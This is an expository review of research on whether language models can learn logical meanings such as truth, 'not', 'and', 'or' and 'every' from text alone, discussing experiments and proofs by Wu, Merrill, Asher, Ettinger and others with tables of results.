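In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested what models with about 87 million parameters had learned about whole formulas. The formulas contained only T (true), F (false), "and", "or", "not" and brackets. Each training sequence was an equation between two formulas with the same truth value, such as "(T and F) = (F or F)". Neither side of an equation was ever just T or F, so the text never directly stated a formula's value.

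One model had the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that predicts the next token. After training, Wu and colleagues gave a simple classifier the model's vectors for pairs of new formulas, and the classifier correctly identified whether the two had the same truth value in 98.8% of cases. With vectors from an untrained model, it did no better than chance. The researchers also had the trained model complete equations such as "formula = (T and __)", where the blank has to match the formula's truth value. Its accuracy averaged 97.0% across five such templates. The formulas averaged about 49 tokens, and a model that treated "and" and "or" alike probably could not evaluate them so reliably.

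The result depended heavily on which equations the training text contained. The table shows the classifier's accuracy for the GPT-2-style model.

| Equations in the training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| a = b | 50.5% |
| a = b and b = a | 50.3% |
| a = b, a = a and b = b | 92.7% |
| all of these | 98.8% |

The model apparently needed examples such as "a = a" to learn what the equals sign meant. English has counterparts to equations, such as "Paris is the capital of France", but people rarely write "Paris is Paris". The experiment shows that a language model can learn the three operators from text alone, but the researchers had arranged the text to make this possible.

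Even a perfect collection of equations would not determine which of T and F stands for truth. If we swap "and" with "or", and T with F, throughout the training text, every correct equation stays correct. For example, "(T and F) = (F or F)" becomes "(F or T) = (T and T)". The equations therefore determine only how the symbols relate to one another. Truthful speech could settle which symbol stands for truth, because truthful speakers assert only what they believe to be true.

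Wu and colleagues were testing a theory from *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021). The paper proves that access to such equations is in principle enough to learn which expressions are equivalent if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that every expression has the same meaning in all contexts. It also describes a language without this property in which no learner can do this.

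To test how much transparency matters, Wu and colleagues altered the language so that "not T" also changed the meaning of every T in a neighbouring part of the formula. The grammar stayed the same, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 79.9%. A second model, which learned by filling gaps as BERT does, completed 95.4% of the equations correctly in the original language but performed at chance in the altered one.

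The constant meaning of "not" is an obstacle for vectors built from word counts, but it helps when the evidence consists of relations between whole formulas, because every formula with "not" then provides evidence about the same operation.

English as a whole is not strongly transparent. Superman and Clark Kent are the same person, but "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false. Wu and colleagues found no sign that the largest versions of GPT-2 and BERT represented this difference. When each sentence combined a verb like "wants" with an ordinary verb like "speaks", a classifier using the models' vectors was right only 50.4% and 51.0% of the time. Both models are old, though, and this difficulty comes from verbs such as "believes" and "wants", not from "not" or "and".

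### Whether "not" is one operation or several

A model could evaluate new formulas correctly without a single rule for "not" if it had learned separately what "not" does to an "and" and what it does to an "or". Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025) tested this in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, using networks that read a formula and produce truth values for its variables that make it true. For "not a and (b or c)", one correct answer is that a is false and b is true. The operators were "and", "or", "not", "if and only if" and exclusive "or", which is true when exactly one side is true.

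Every type of network tested gave correct answers for at least 87% of new formulas of familiar kinds. Random truth values for the variables would make a formula true half the time on average, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers then rewrote the training formulas to remove a particular combination, such as "not" applied directly to an "or", while keeping "not" and "or" in other combinations.

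The networks could handle most of the missing combinations, but standard transformers failed when the missing combination was "not" applied to another operator, even in the simplest formulas. For example, "not (a or b)" is true only when a and b are both false, which a network with a general rule for "not" could work out from what it had learned about "or". Langedijk and colleagues conclude that the transformers had to learn negation separately for each operator. Designs with more built-in structure, such as an encoding of the formula's tree, did better in two of three cases but still performed worse on these combinations than on others.

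These networks had under 2 million parameters and learned from formulas paired with solutions rather than by predicting text. A large language model's training text contains "not" in so many constructions that few simple combinations are likely to be completely new to the model. But this makes it harder to assess what the model has learned about "not", because learning many separate cases can look much like learning the rule.

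### Entailment from the order of sentences

Ordinary text contains few equations between sentences, but it contains enormous numbers of sentences that follow one another. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, build on a theorem about this kind of evidence, which two of them had helped to prove in 2022. In its simplest form, the theorem concerns speakers who know the facts and choose at random among the true sentences. They keep adding sentences until they happen to choose the option of ending the text, which is always available. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y. Then x entails y exactly when

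p(xy) = p(xx)

When x and y are both true, the speaker is just as likely to say "x, y" as "x, x", because each true sentence has the same chance of coming next. When x is true and y is false, the speaker might say "x, x" but will never say "x, y". So p(xx) and p(xy) are equal if y is true in every situation in which x is true, and otherwise p(xx) is larger.

Suppose a speaker has 0, 1, 2 or 3 cats, with equal probability, and can either end the text or say "I have at least one cat", "at least two cats" or "at least three cats". Let x be "at least two" and y be "at least one". With two cats, three of the four options are truthful, so the chance of saying x and then y is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

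| Number of cats | Truthful options | x then y | x then x | y then y | y then x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Average | | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.106 | 0.043 |

The equality p(xy) = p(xx) shows that "at least two" (x) entails "at least one" (y). The reverse does not hold, as p(yx) is 0.043 and p(yy) is 0.106. Someone who knew no English could work out the direction of the entailment from these frequencies.

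The same numbers apply to "and" and "or". In the table, "at least three cats" can be replaced with "it is cold and windy", "at least two cats" with "it is cold", and "at least one cat" with "it is cold or windy". If the four combinations of cold and windy are equally likely, every column stays the same. The frequencies show that "it is cold and windy" entails "it is cold", and that "it is cold" entails "it is cold or windy", but not whether the text is about cats or the weather. In this example, the frequencies carry information about logical relations and none about the topic, which is the opposite of what the argument from word distributions would lead one to expect.

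Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random. They usually avoid telling people what they already know, so after "I have two cats" they are unlikely to add "I have a cat". The theorem has a second version for speakers who prefer informative sentences and avoid long or complicated ones. For these speakers, if x entails y, then

p(xy) / p(x, end) = p(yy) / p(y, end)

where p(x, end) is the probability that the text consists of x alone. The left side compares the probability of saying y after x with the probability of stopping there. The right side makes the same comparison after the speaker has already said y, when repeating it would add nothing. If the two sides are equal, y is as redundant after x as it is after itself. The original theorem stated that this happens only when x entails y, but a later correction, which Merrill and colleagues restate, adds an exception. The two sides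 can also be almost equal when y nearly contradicts x.

In practice, estimating these probabilities by counting sentences would take far too much text. The researchers who proved the theorem estimated that a learner would need about 10^10 training sentences to detect entailment between four-word sentences, roughly the amount of text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The estimate rises to about 10^17 for ten-word sentences, because each extra word multiplies the requirement by about 21.

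A language model can do better than counting because it can estimate the probability of a sentence that was not in its training data from similar ones that were. In a simulation with three possible situations and seven sentences, even a simple model, which predicted each sentence from the previous two, was better than raw counts at separating entailments from non-entailments. But the formula depends on p(yy), the probability that the same sentence occurs twice in a row. Such repetition is rare in real text, so a model can predict text well overall while estimating p(yy) badly.

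### A signal in the opposite direction

Merrill and colleagues applied the test for informative speakers to models ranging from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. They used four large collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. For each pair, they subtracted the logarithm of the formula's right side from the logarithm of its left side. According to the theory, the result should be near zero for entailments and higher for other pairs.

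The models' probabilities contained information about entailment, and better language models generally gave a stronger signal. But the signal was in the wrong direction, because scores were higher for entailments than for other pairs. This was true even after the researchers removed contradictory pairs, which are unlikely under almost any theory. So the models gave entailed sentences a higher probability than the theory predicted.

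One possible reason is that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. Merrill and colleagues looked for sentences that the five sentences before them already entailed, using two automatic classifiers and checking the results by hand. The share of such sentences ranged from 0.24% in a Wikipedia sample to 1.88% in a news sample. They roughly estimated that speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce such sentences less than 0.01% of the time. About 44% of the examples were repetitions, often for emphasis. One restaurant reviewer complained of finding a lemon in a beer and then added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions.

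Merrill and colleagues considered two explanations for the reversal. The first is that people might repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. If so, repeating the first sentence in the test several times should restore the predicted direction, because the listener is then unlikely to have missed it. The direction stayed reversed with five repetitions. The researchers prefer the second explanation, that people often give reasons before a conclusion to make it easier to understand. The conclusion is then likely to come next, even though it adds nothing new. They acknowledge that this account is still incomplete. Errors in the models' probabilities could also have produced the reversal.

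They also tested specific kinds of words with template sentences. In the set for "and" and "or", "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia" but not "I saw James and Olivia". The original test worked better than the reversed one on this set, as it mostly did for pairs with numbers, such as "at least two of the crops failed" and "at least one of the crops failed". With quantifiers, the signal was reversed. But the non-entailed sentences in that set contradicted the first sentence, as "none of the crops failed" contradicts "all of the crops failed", so we would expect them to have a low probability anyway.

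The result for "and" and "or", which seems to support the theory, may simply reflect how rare "or" is in sentences like "I saw James or Olivia". That sentence is unusual in any situation, while "I saw James and Olivia" is common. The formula is supposed to cancel out such differences through p(yy). However, transformers tend to copy earlier text, and Merrill and colleagues note that they may therefore overestimate p(yy). If a model assigns a high probability to repeating almost any sentence that has just occurred, p(yy) no longer corrects for how unusual the sentence is.

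A model could still learn from a reversed signal. But if the signal's direction differs between constructions, no single rule about which sentences come after which in text will identify entailments. The model would have to learn when people repeat themselves, which depends on much more than logic.

### When speakers are sometimes wrong

The theorem assumes speakers who never say anything false, but real text contains mistakes and lies. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, argue that these can also lead a model to track truth. They hypothesize that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to claim that the Earth is flat. A model that registers the first claim as false can therefore better predict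 what comes next.

They tested this with artificial texts that state two facts, such as the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. In a proportion ρ of the texts both answers are correct, and in the rest both are random. If there are very many possible answers, knowing which kind of text it is reading improves a model's prediction of the second answer by an average of

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

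bits. This is 1 bit when half of the texts are correct and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even in the second case, small transformers learned to make the distinction. They first memorised the facts and later developed an internal direction that separated true texts from false ones.

This could be a starting point for learning that "not" reverses truth. But the artificial texts contained no negation, so the experiment does not show that a model would learn to reverse the direction when it reads "not". "True" in these texts also meant only the answer that usually went with a subject. Ravfogel and colleagues mention earlier work in which the direction that separates true from false statements in large models could shift when the statements contained negation.

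The evidence from real text is also open to another interpretation. In a collection of news articles, 2.1% of the events that annotators were certain about had the label "false". Two events from the same article were both "false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an article that correctly reports that a strike did not take place would contain a "false" event. The clustering may partly reflect articles with several denials rather than several errors.

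### What a sentence entails and what its speaker meant

A speaker's intended meaning can be harder to recover than what a sentence entails. "All the guests did not arrive" can mean that no guests arrived or that only some did. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, prove a limit on how often anyone can identify the intended meaning from the words of an utterance alone. If M is the meaning, U the utterance and C the context, the limit depends on

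H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning once the utterance is known. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain if the context were also known, and the second is the uncertainty that the context would remove. If speakers use the sentence about the guests equally often for each of its two meanings, the left side is 1 bit. If the context always makes the intended meaning clear, the first term on the right is 0 and the second is 1 bit. A system given only the sentence will then identify the intended meaning half the time, however much text it was trained on.

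Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as part of the context, so a language model that has read the preceding paragraphs has some of the information that the limit assumes is missing. The limit also concerns which meaning a speaker intended, whereas the theorem about truthful speakers concerns relations between sentences whose meanings are fixed. A model that cannot tell which meaning a speaker intended could still learn that, if there were any guests, "none of the guests arrived" entails "not all of the guests arrived".

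## Two proofs that language models cannot learn "every" or "not"

Nicholas Asher, of the computer science institute IRIT in Toulouse, has argued with several colleagues that language models of any size cannot learn certain logical meanings. The first mathematical proof concerns "every" and the second concerns "not". Their conclusions depend on their assumptions and on how they define learning.

### "Every object is blue" as a set of strings

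In *Limits for learning with Language Models*, Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023) ask whether a model can learn which situations make "every object is blue" true. They describe each situation with a string of short sentences, one per object, such as "a₁ is blue, a₂ is not blue, a₃ is blue". Three objects give 2³ = 8 possible strings, and "every object is blue" is true for only one of them. An infinitely long string describes an infinite collection of objects.

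The learner has to work out which strings fit a sentence. If it has seen only situations with three objects, it cannot distinguish "every object is blue" from "the first three objects are blue", because both sentences fit the same strings. Asher and colleagues therefore require the learner to get strings of all lengths right, including infinite ones.

A model effectively learns a meaning, in their definition, if a finite amount of training leads to the following result. There is a fixed level α such that the fitting strings, and no others, have a probability above α, and the fitting strings were below α before training. These are probabilities given the meaning in question, here "every object is blue". A language model computes the probability of a string by multiplying the probabilities of its parts, each given what came before:

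P(w₁w₂…wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is normally below 1, so the product shrinks as the string gets longer. Asher and colleagues assume that it eventually falls below any fixed level. Suppose that after "every object is blue", a model always gives "is blue" a probability of 0.99 for the next object. The fitting string then has a probability of 0.90 for 10 objects, 0.37 for 100 and 0.0066 for 500. Whatever α is, the probability of a long enough fitting string will be below it, so the model has not effectively learned "every".

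A second version of the proof replaces this assumption with two others. Before training, the model treats all hypotheses about the meaning as equally likely, and it can't use what it learns about short strings to draw conclusions about longer ones. After a row of blue objects, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to describe each of the next ten as blue or not blue, and the model treats the all-blue description as no more likely than any other. Asher and colleagues conclude that every model has a maximum length beyond which it cannot learn "every", even for finite collections.

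Asher and colleagues then extend the result using the Borel hierarchy, which ranks sets of infinite strings by how complicated they are to define. The lowest level contains conditions that a finite beginning of the string always settles, such as "the first three objects are blue". The next level contains "some object is blue", which a finite beginning can confirm but never refute, and "every object is blue", which it can refute but never confirm. A finite beginning can neither confirm nor refute "infinitely many objects are blue", which is at a higher level still. Under the same assumptions, language models can learn only the lowest level. Asher and colleagues think this is probably enough for many nouns, verbs and adjectives but not for words such as "some", "always", "never" and "if". They thus divide words in a similar way to the topic-independence argument, but their reason doesn't involve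 topics.

### Whether the definition asks for too much

For the model that gives "is blue" a probability of 0.99 each time, the table below compares the fitting string with a string in which one particular object is not blue.

| Objects | All blue | One exception |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.0091 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.0037 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 0.000066 |

The correct string is 99 times as likely as the incorrect one at every length. But no single probability threshold separates correct from incorrect strings across all lengths, because the correct string for 500 objects is less likely than the incorrect one for 10. Linguists face a similar problem with grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that raw probability is poor at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in general, but that comparing the probabilities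 of two sentences with nearly the same meaning is informative.

This example also casts doubt on the claim about a maximum length. The definition applies to strings of one length at a time, so α can differ between 10 objects and 500. The model in the table effectively learns "every" for each finite length and fails only for infinite strings, where the correct string has a probability of zero. The paper's step from infinite to finite collections covers a model that accepts an incorrect infinite string, but not one that gives the correct string too low a probability.

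The proof has another gap, which a later result can close. The proof assumes that probabilities that keep falling must eventually fall below any positive level, but the product 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … keeps falling and never goes below 1/2. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) proves that a standard transformer's last normalisation step keeps the vector behind each prediction within fixed bounds. With a fixed vocabulary, this implies that no next token's probability can exceed a fixed limit below 1. The probability of a long string therefore does shrink towards zero, but it does so whether or not the model has understood "every".

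A model that reads a list and answers "yes" or "no" avoids the problem. It can start with "yes" and switch permanently to "no" at the first object that is not blue. This works for a list of any length, and the probability of the answer is not a product with one factor per object. Similarly, in the first-order logic described in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), a formula such as "the token at every position is 'blue'" is either true or false of each string, rather than having a probability.

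The second version of the proof avoids string probabilities but assumes that experience with short lists gives no information about longer ones. This rules out most of what learning involves, because no learner could then generalise to longer lists. A transformer applies the same parameters to every object in a list, so training on short lists changes how it processes long ones. Asher and colleagues say they do not know whether their results hold under different assumptions about learning.

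Other researchers define learning by whether a model trained on short inputs gives correct answers on longer ones. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) finds limits under such a definition too, even when models write out intermediate steps. With a fixed set of symbols and standard position encodings, transformers can learn only problems in a class called TC⁰. That class includes everything that first-order formulas can express, so this limit does not rule out learning "every object is blue".

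### Testing "every" on lists

The experiments in the 2023 paper asked for yes-or-no answers, so they did not test the quantity that the proof is about. Asher and colleagues trained two older models, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, to answer questions about short texts. They then gave BERT-large descriptions such as "My car is blue. My house is blue" and asked whether everything was blue. It was right in all five examples where the two objects had the same colour and wrong in all five where they did not, as a model that always answers "yes" would be. RoBERTa-large was right about all nine lists without an exception, but about only 4 of the 53 lists with an exception. It was wrong about all 45 of those 53 that had five or more objects.

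These are striking failures, but a limit on very long strings does not explain a failure with two objects. The paper also reports a few anecdotal tests from January 2023 of newer systems. ChatGPT said that everything on a shirt was blue, although the user had not given the colour of fifteen hearts. GPT-3.5 read about three hats, two of them blue, and correctly answered that not all were blue, but wrongly said that only one was.

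The 2023 proof seems to have drawn no published reply, but some of its authors later ran a more informative experiment. In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to judge whether every number in a list was positive. The training lists had at most 40 numbers, most of them close to zero. The models also judged substantially longer lists of similar numbers correctly, in tests with up to 200 numbers. The second version of the proof rules out this kind of generalisation.

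The models failed when a list contained an unusually large number. In one example, including 70 in the list caused the model to classify all the numbers as positive when some were not. The model could still tell whether any single number was positive, so the information was available but not used. The researchers trace this failure to softmax, the function that attention heads use to divide their weight between positions. Softmax gives each position a weight proportional to e raised to its score, so a position whose score is 4 lower than another's gets only e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, times as much weight. The number 70 received almost all the weight, and the rest of the list had hardly any effect. Replacing softmax with a function that grows more slowly reduced errors on both lists with large numbers and long lists.

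Two larger models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, did not generalise to longer lists when given five worked examples, and training the smaller one on lists of up to 40 numbers did not fix this. But the models had to give a separate verdict on each initial part of the list, without any working, so a model that understood "every" could still fail by losing its place in a long answer.

These later experiments support a better version of the authors' case than the proof does. Someone who understands "every" can apply it to unfamiliar things, and the small transformer could not apply it to a list containing 70. Naim, Bolte and Asher make a similar distinction between success on inputs like those in training and success on all inputs. They trained transformers to work out a function from examples in the prompt. For straight-line functions, the average squared error rose from 0.000009 when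 the coefficients lay between −1 and 1, as in training, to 27 when they lay between −10 and 10, although ordinary regression would still have been exact. These results are good evidence that success on familiar inputs does not establish that a model has learned a general rule, but much weaker evidence that text cannot teach "every", since errors on the number lists fell after a change to one component of the network.

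### The probability of a string and the probability that it is true

The argument about "not" starts from how language models distribute probability over strings. In *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, Asher and Bhar (2024) call a response a "strong hallucination" if logic rules it out whatever the facts are. Formally, a model strongly hallucinates when the probability it assigns to a claim differs significantly from every probability the claim could coherently have.

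Exactly one of "it is raining" and "it is not raining" is true, so their probabilities of being true must add up to 1. A language model's probabilities add up to 1 over all strings of a given length, so if any other string has a positive probability, the probabilities of these two must add up to less than 1. Every logical truth should also have a probability of 1, but a distribution over strings can give that probability to only one string. Asher and Bhar conclude that language models must strongly hallucinate.

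The problem with this argument is that it compares two different quantities, as these invented numbers illustrate:

| Sentence | Chance that it comes next | Chance that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| It is raining | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| It is not raining | 0.001 | 0.6 |
| It is raining or it is not raining | 0.000001 | 1 |

Only one sentence can come next, so the probabilities of the sentences in the first column and all other possible next sentences must add up to 1. Many sentences can be true at once, so the values in the last column can add up to more than 1. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) defines this second kind of probability as the degree of belief that a sentence is true. It gives every valid sentence a value of 1, and adds the values of two sentences to get the value of "one or the other" only when they cannot both be true.

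Asher and Bhar's proof correctly shows that the probability of a sentence coming next is not the probability that it is true, but this does not show that the model makes logical errors. A person who never says anything false will sometimes say "it is raining", sometimes "it is not raining" and usually something else. The chances of hearing the first two add up to less than 1, so by this standard that person would be strongly hallucinating. Research on conversation often distinguishes the two probabilities. In *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021), a speaker can assert a sentence once the probability that it is true passes a threshold. Several sentences can pass it at once, although the speaker can say only one of them next.

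Asher and Bhar's best reply, and a reasonable one, is that a language model's outputs come from its string probabilities, so if these do not respect logic, nothing else guarantees that the outputs will. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that pretraining alone aims at matching text, not at truth. It holds that a model's internal states can come to aim at truth in other ways, such as through further training that rewards truthful answers. But outputs can be logical even if the probabilities of a sentence and its negation do not add up to 1. A model could avoid contradictions by making "it is not raining" very unlikely after writing "it is raining". String probabilities can also contain logical information without being probabilities of truth, as the theorem about entailment and truthful speakers shows.

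Asher and Bhar also argue that the probability of a chain of reasoning falls with each step, so a model will eventually make a mistake. Part of this fall is harmless. If each of ten steps can be worded in two equally good ways, a model that never makes a mistake still gives any particular version a probability of 1/1,024. Mistakes come only from the probability given to invalid steps. If that is 1% at each step, and the model never corrects an error, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps is about 63%. The argument is a fair warning about long chains, but the size of the risk depends on error rates that the proof does not provide.

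### Questions with only two answers

When "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, their probabilities add up to 1, so the first part of the argument no longer applies. Each question also has its own distribution, so a model can give "yes" a probability close to 1 for any number of logical truths.

Asher and Bhar trained BERT and RoBERTa on general question answering, then gave them statements such as "There was no red car" and asked "Was there a red car?" The large models answered every question correctly, while the small ones mostly answered "no" regardless of the statement. Before this training, BERT's summary vectors for the positive and negative statements had cosine similarities of at least 0.986. Afterwards, the similarities for BERT-large were between 0.34 and 0.38. Asher and Bhar suggest that the large models may have succeeded because the task offers two mutually exclusive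 answers. The test used only five sentence patterns and six colours, but it shows that a model can learn to distinguish some negated statements from positive ones.

A model limited to answering "yes" or "no" can still be inconsistent between questions. It might give "yes" a probability of 0.7 for "Is it raining?" and 0.6 for "Is it not raining?" If these are probabilities of truth, they should add up to 1, so a total of 1.3 would be a real logical error. The proof does not establish whether models make such errors, which would have to be tested by experiment.

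### Negation as 1 − p

Asher and Bhar's remedy treats "not" as an operation on probabilities instead of as another token. The model computes a probability p for the sentence without "not", and a separate rule gives the negated sentence a probability of 1 − p. Negating twice restores p. Another rule handles a negated premise:

P(a | not b) = P(a) × (1 − P(b | a)) / (1 − P(b))

Suppose the probability is 0.5 that the ground is wet, 0.4 that it is raining, and 0.7 that it is raining if the ground is wet. Then the probability that the ground is wet if it is not raining is 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.25.

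These rules are correct for probabilities of truth, but a language model's string probabilities are tiny for almost all sentences. "Two plus two is four" is unlikely to be the next sentence in most texts, so the rules would give its negation a probability close to 1. Asher and Bhar propose reinterpreting the model's probability as a measure of all the continuations consistent with a sentence. This measure would be closer to a probability of truth, but next-token training does not directly provide it. The remedy is more plausible when a model chooses between a few alternatives. In one of their examples, a model completes "the capital of France is" with Paris (0.8), Toulouse (0.15) or Marseille (0.05). The negation rule then gives "the capital of France is not Paris" a probability of 0.2, the Toulouse version 0.85 and the Marseille version 0.95. These values sum to 2, which is fine because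 more than one of the negated sentences can be true.

In a fill-in-the-blank test, Asher and Bhar counted how often a model completed a sentence and its negation with the same word. For example, BERT chose "school" to complete both a sentence about where a teacher most likely teaches and its negation.

| Model | Pairs | Pretrained | After question-answering training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
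| RoBERTa-large | 51 | 32 | 10 | 0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2,926 | 1,038 | 743 | 0 |
| BERT-large | 51 | 30 | 17 | 0 |
| BERT-large | 2,926 | 970 | 814 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the method, which takes the model's five most likely words for the positive sentence and reverses their order, so the most likely word always comes last. The result can still be odd. RoBERTa completed one sentence to say that Warsaw is the most diverse city in Poland, and the method completed the negated version to say that it is not the most diverse place there. The test counts this as a success because the words differ.

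The third task was to judge whether one sentence entails another when one or both contain negation. The dataset based on RTE has two labels, entailment and no entailment, while the one based on SNLI has entailment, contradiction and neutral. Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023, labeled the pairs without negation, and rules then converted its labels into labels for the negated versions. For instance, if a sentence entails "the girl is riding her bike", it contradicts "the girl is not riding her bike". The table shows accuracy on the negated versions.

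| Dataset and model | Llama 2 alone | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| RTE-based, prompted | 71% | 80% |
| SNLI-based, prompted | 43% | 72% |
| SNLI-based, fine-tuned on positive examples | 46% | 73% |

These gains are large, although the 91% improvement that the paper's introduction reports on one dataset does not match its tables. The largest gains came when the first sentence was negated. In those cases, the prompted model got only 11% to 12% right on the SNLI-based data, far below the third expected from random guessing. Its errors were therefore systematic, but they could have come from the prompt as well as from negation. Asher and Bhar found that small changes to the prompt made a considerable difference.

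The remedy also relied on the researchers to mark which part of each sentence "not" applied to, since "a man with blue shoes was not sleeping" still implies that there was a man with blue shoes. When people instead of Llama labeled the sentences without negation, the rules reached 94% on the RTE-based data and 96% on the SNLI-based data. Most of the remedy's remaining errors therefore came from Llama's labels for sentences without "not".

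## How language models answer negated sentences and questions

Many other researchers have tested how language models handle "not" by asking them to complete sentences, answer questions, follow instructions, or judge whether a conclusion follows. A model can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another. Its release date also matters, because many of the best-known failures come from models released between 2018 and 2022.

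### A robin is not a bird

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, gave BERT sentences such as "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ...". For each of 18 nouns, Ettinger compared the probabilities of the noun's own category ("bird") and a wrong one ("tree"). Both versions of BERT, with 110 million and 340 million parameters, gave the higher probability to the word that made the sentence true in every affirmative sentence and in none of the negated ones. After "A robin is not a", the larger version's five most likely words were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly".

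People can show a similar pattern for a fraction of a second. Ettinger took the nouns from Fischler and colleagues, who in 1983 measured the N400 while people read such sentences. The N400 is an electrical brain response, recorded at the scalp, that comes about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word fits its context badly. By this measure, "bird" fitted better than "tree" after "a robin is", and adding "not" did not reverse this. In 2008, Nieuwland and Kuperberg tested negations that someone might have a reason to use, such as "Most smokers find that quitting is not very easy". The N400 then differed between true and false sentences, but it still did not differ for negations that sounded unnatural, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very bad".

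Ettinger also gave BERT 16 items from the 2008 study. The table shows how often the true word had the higher probability.

| Model | Natural, affirmative | Natural, negated | Less natural, affirmative | Less natural, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.5% | 87.5% | 75% | 0% |
| BERT-large | 75% | 100% | 75% | 0% |

The scores come in steps of 12.5 points, so each rests on very few comparisons, but the difference between the two negated columns is large. Ettinger doubts that naturalness explains it and thinks that BERT had seen more natural statements in training. BERT-large's top five words after "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very" included both "easy" and "difficult", which suggests a fairly weak grasp of the negation even in a natural sentence.

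The resemblance to people is limited, because BERT's first prediction in a completion test is also its final answer. People with a moment to think know that "a robin is not a bird" is false, regardless of how their brains responded in the first 400 milliseconds.

### Birds cannot fly

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) ran a much larger test of the same kind. They inserted a negation into 42,867 fill-in-the-blank facts and checked whether each model's first choice changed. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ..." with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability after "cannot". In the largest group of facts, BERT-large's first choice stayed the same in 45.0% of pairs, compared with 89.4% for a version of ELMo, an older type of network.

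Kassner and Schütze also compared the full rankings of possible answers, because a changed first choice does not prove that a model has understood "not". Negating a sentence such as "Einstein was born in ..." usually changed BERT-large's ranking less than replacing "Einstein" with "Newton" did. The model was also easily misled without negation. Putting "Talk?" before "Birds can ..." changed its answer from "fly" to "talk".

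To test whether language models handle negation poorly because negated sentences are too rare in ordinary text, Kassner and Schütze trained a new BERT-base model on artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negated sentences. The text described 200 invented subjects in ten groups, and all members of a group had the same properties. For 70% of the subjects, the text contained both kinds of sentence, such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". For the rest, it contained only one kind, and the model had to supply the other. The model correctly completed about 90% of the sentences it had seen, but only about 20% of the new ones. After further training on sentences labelled true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly.

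Kassner and Schütze take this as evidence that negation is hard to learn from prediction alone, but the model's trouble may have been with generalising from a small artificial text rather than with negation. The model could have supplied the missing sentences without understanding "not", by noticing which subjects belonged together and copying from the rest of the group, but it failed to do even that.

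Jang, Mtumbuka and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *Beyond Distributional Hypothesis*, put the blame on learning from contexts, which are almost the same for a negated sentence as for the original. They counted how often a model's first choice for a negated query was an answer to the query without "not". With 3,360 queries, the larger version did worse in all three families they tested:

| Family | Base version | Large version |
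|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| RoBERTa | 11.5% | 15.7% |
| ALBERT | 4.2% | 9.2% |

They then trained the models to judge whether a dictionary definition matched a word, using about 150,000 definitions. This cut RoBERTa-large's error rate from 15.7% to 6.6%, but BERT-large's only from 13.3% to 11.4%.

These results support the argument against learning "not" from distributions less directly than they appear to, because the measure counts only one kind of mistake. A model that answered "table" to every query would have a perfect score. Larger models have learned more facts, so they are more likely to produce "fly" when the query is about birds, and the extra training on definitions may have made such answers less likely. The effects of size and of the definitions could therefore both occur without any difference in how the models handle "not".

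### Negation with some context

Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) argue in *Context Matters* that the earlier tests confused two problems. A model that completes "Birds cannot ..." with "fly" may have ignored "not", or it may have failed to identify what sort of conversation it is in. "Birds cannot fly" is false on its own, but someone looking at an ostrich might well say it.

Their own test supplied the context, with typical items such as "Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw. However, she does like to ...", where "draw" is the one verb that has to be wrong. To make the test hard, they often chose the verb that the model had rated most likely for a printer called Jessica. In the positive version, Jessica tries to draw as often as possible, so repeating the verb is fine.

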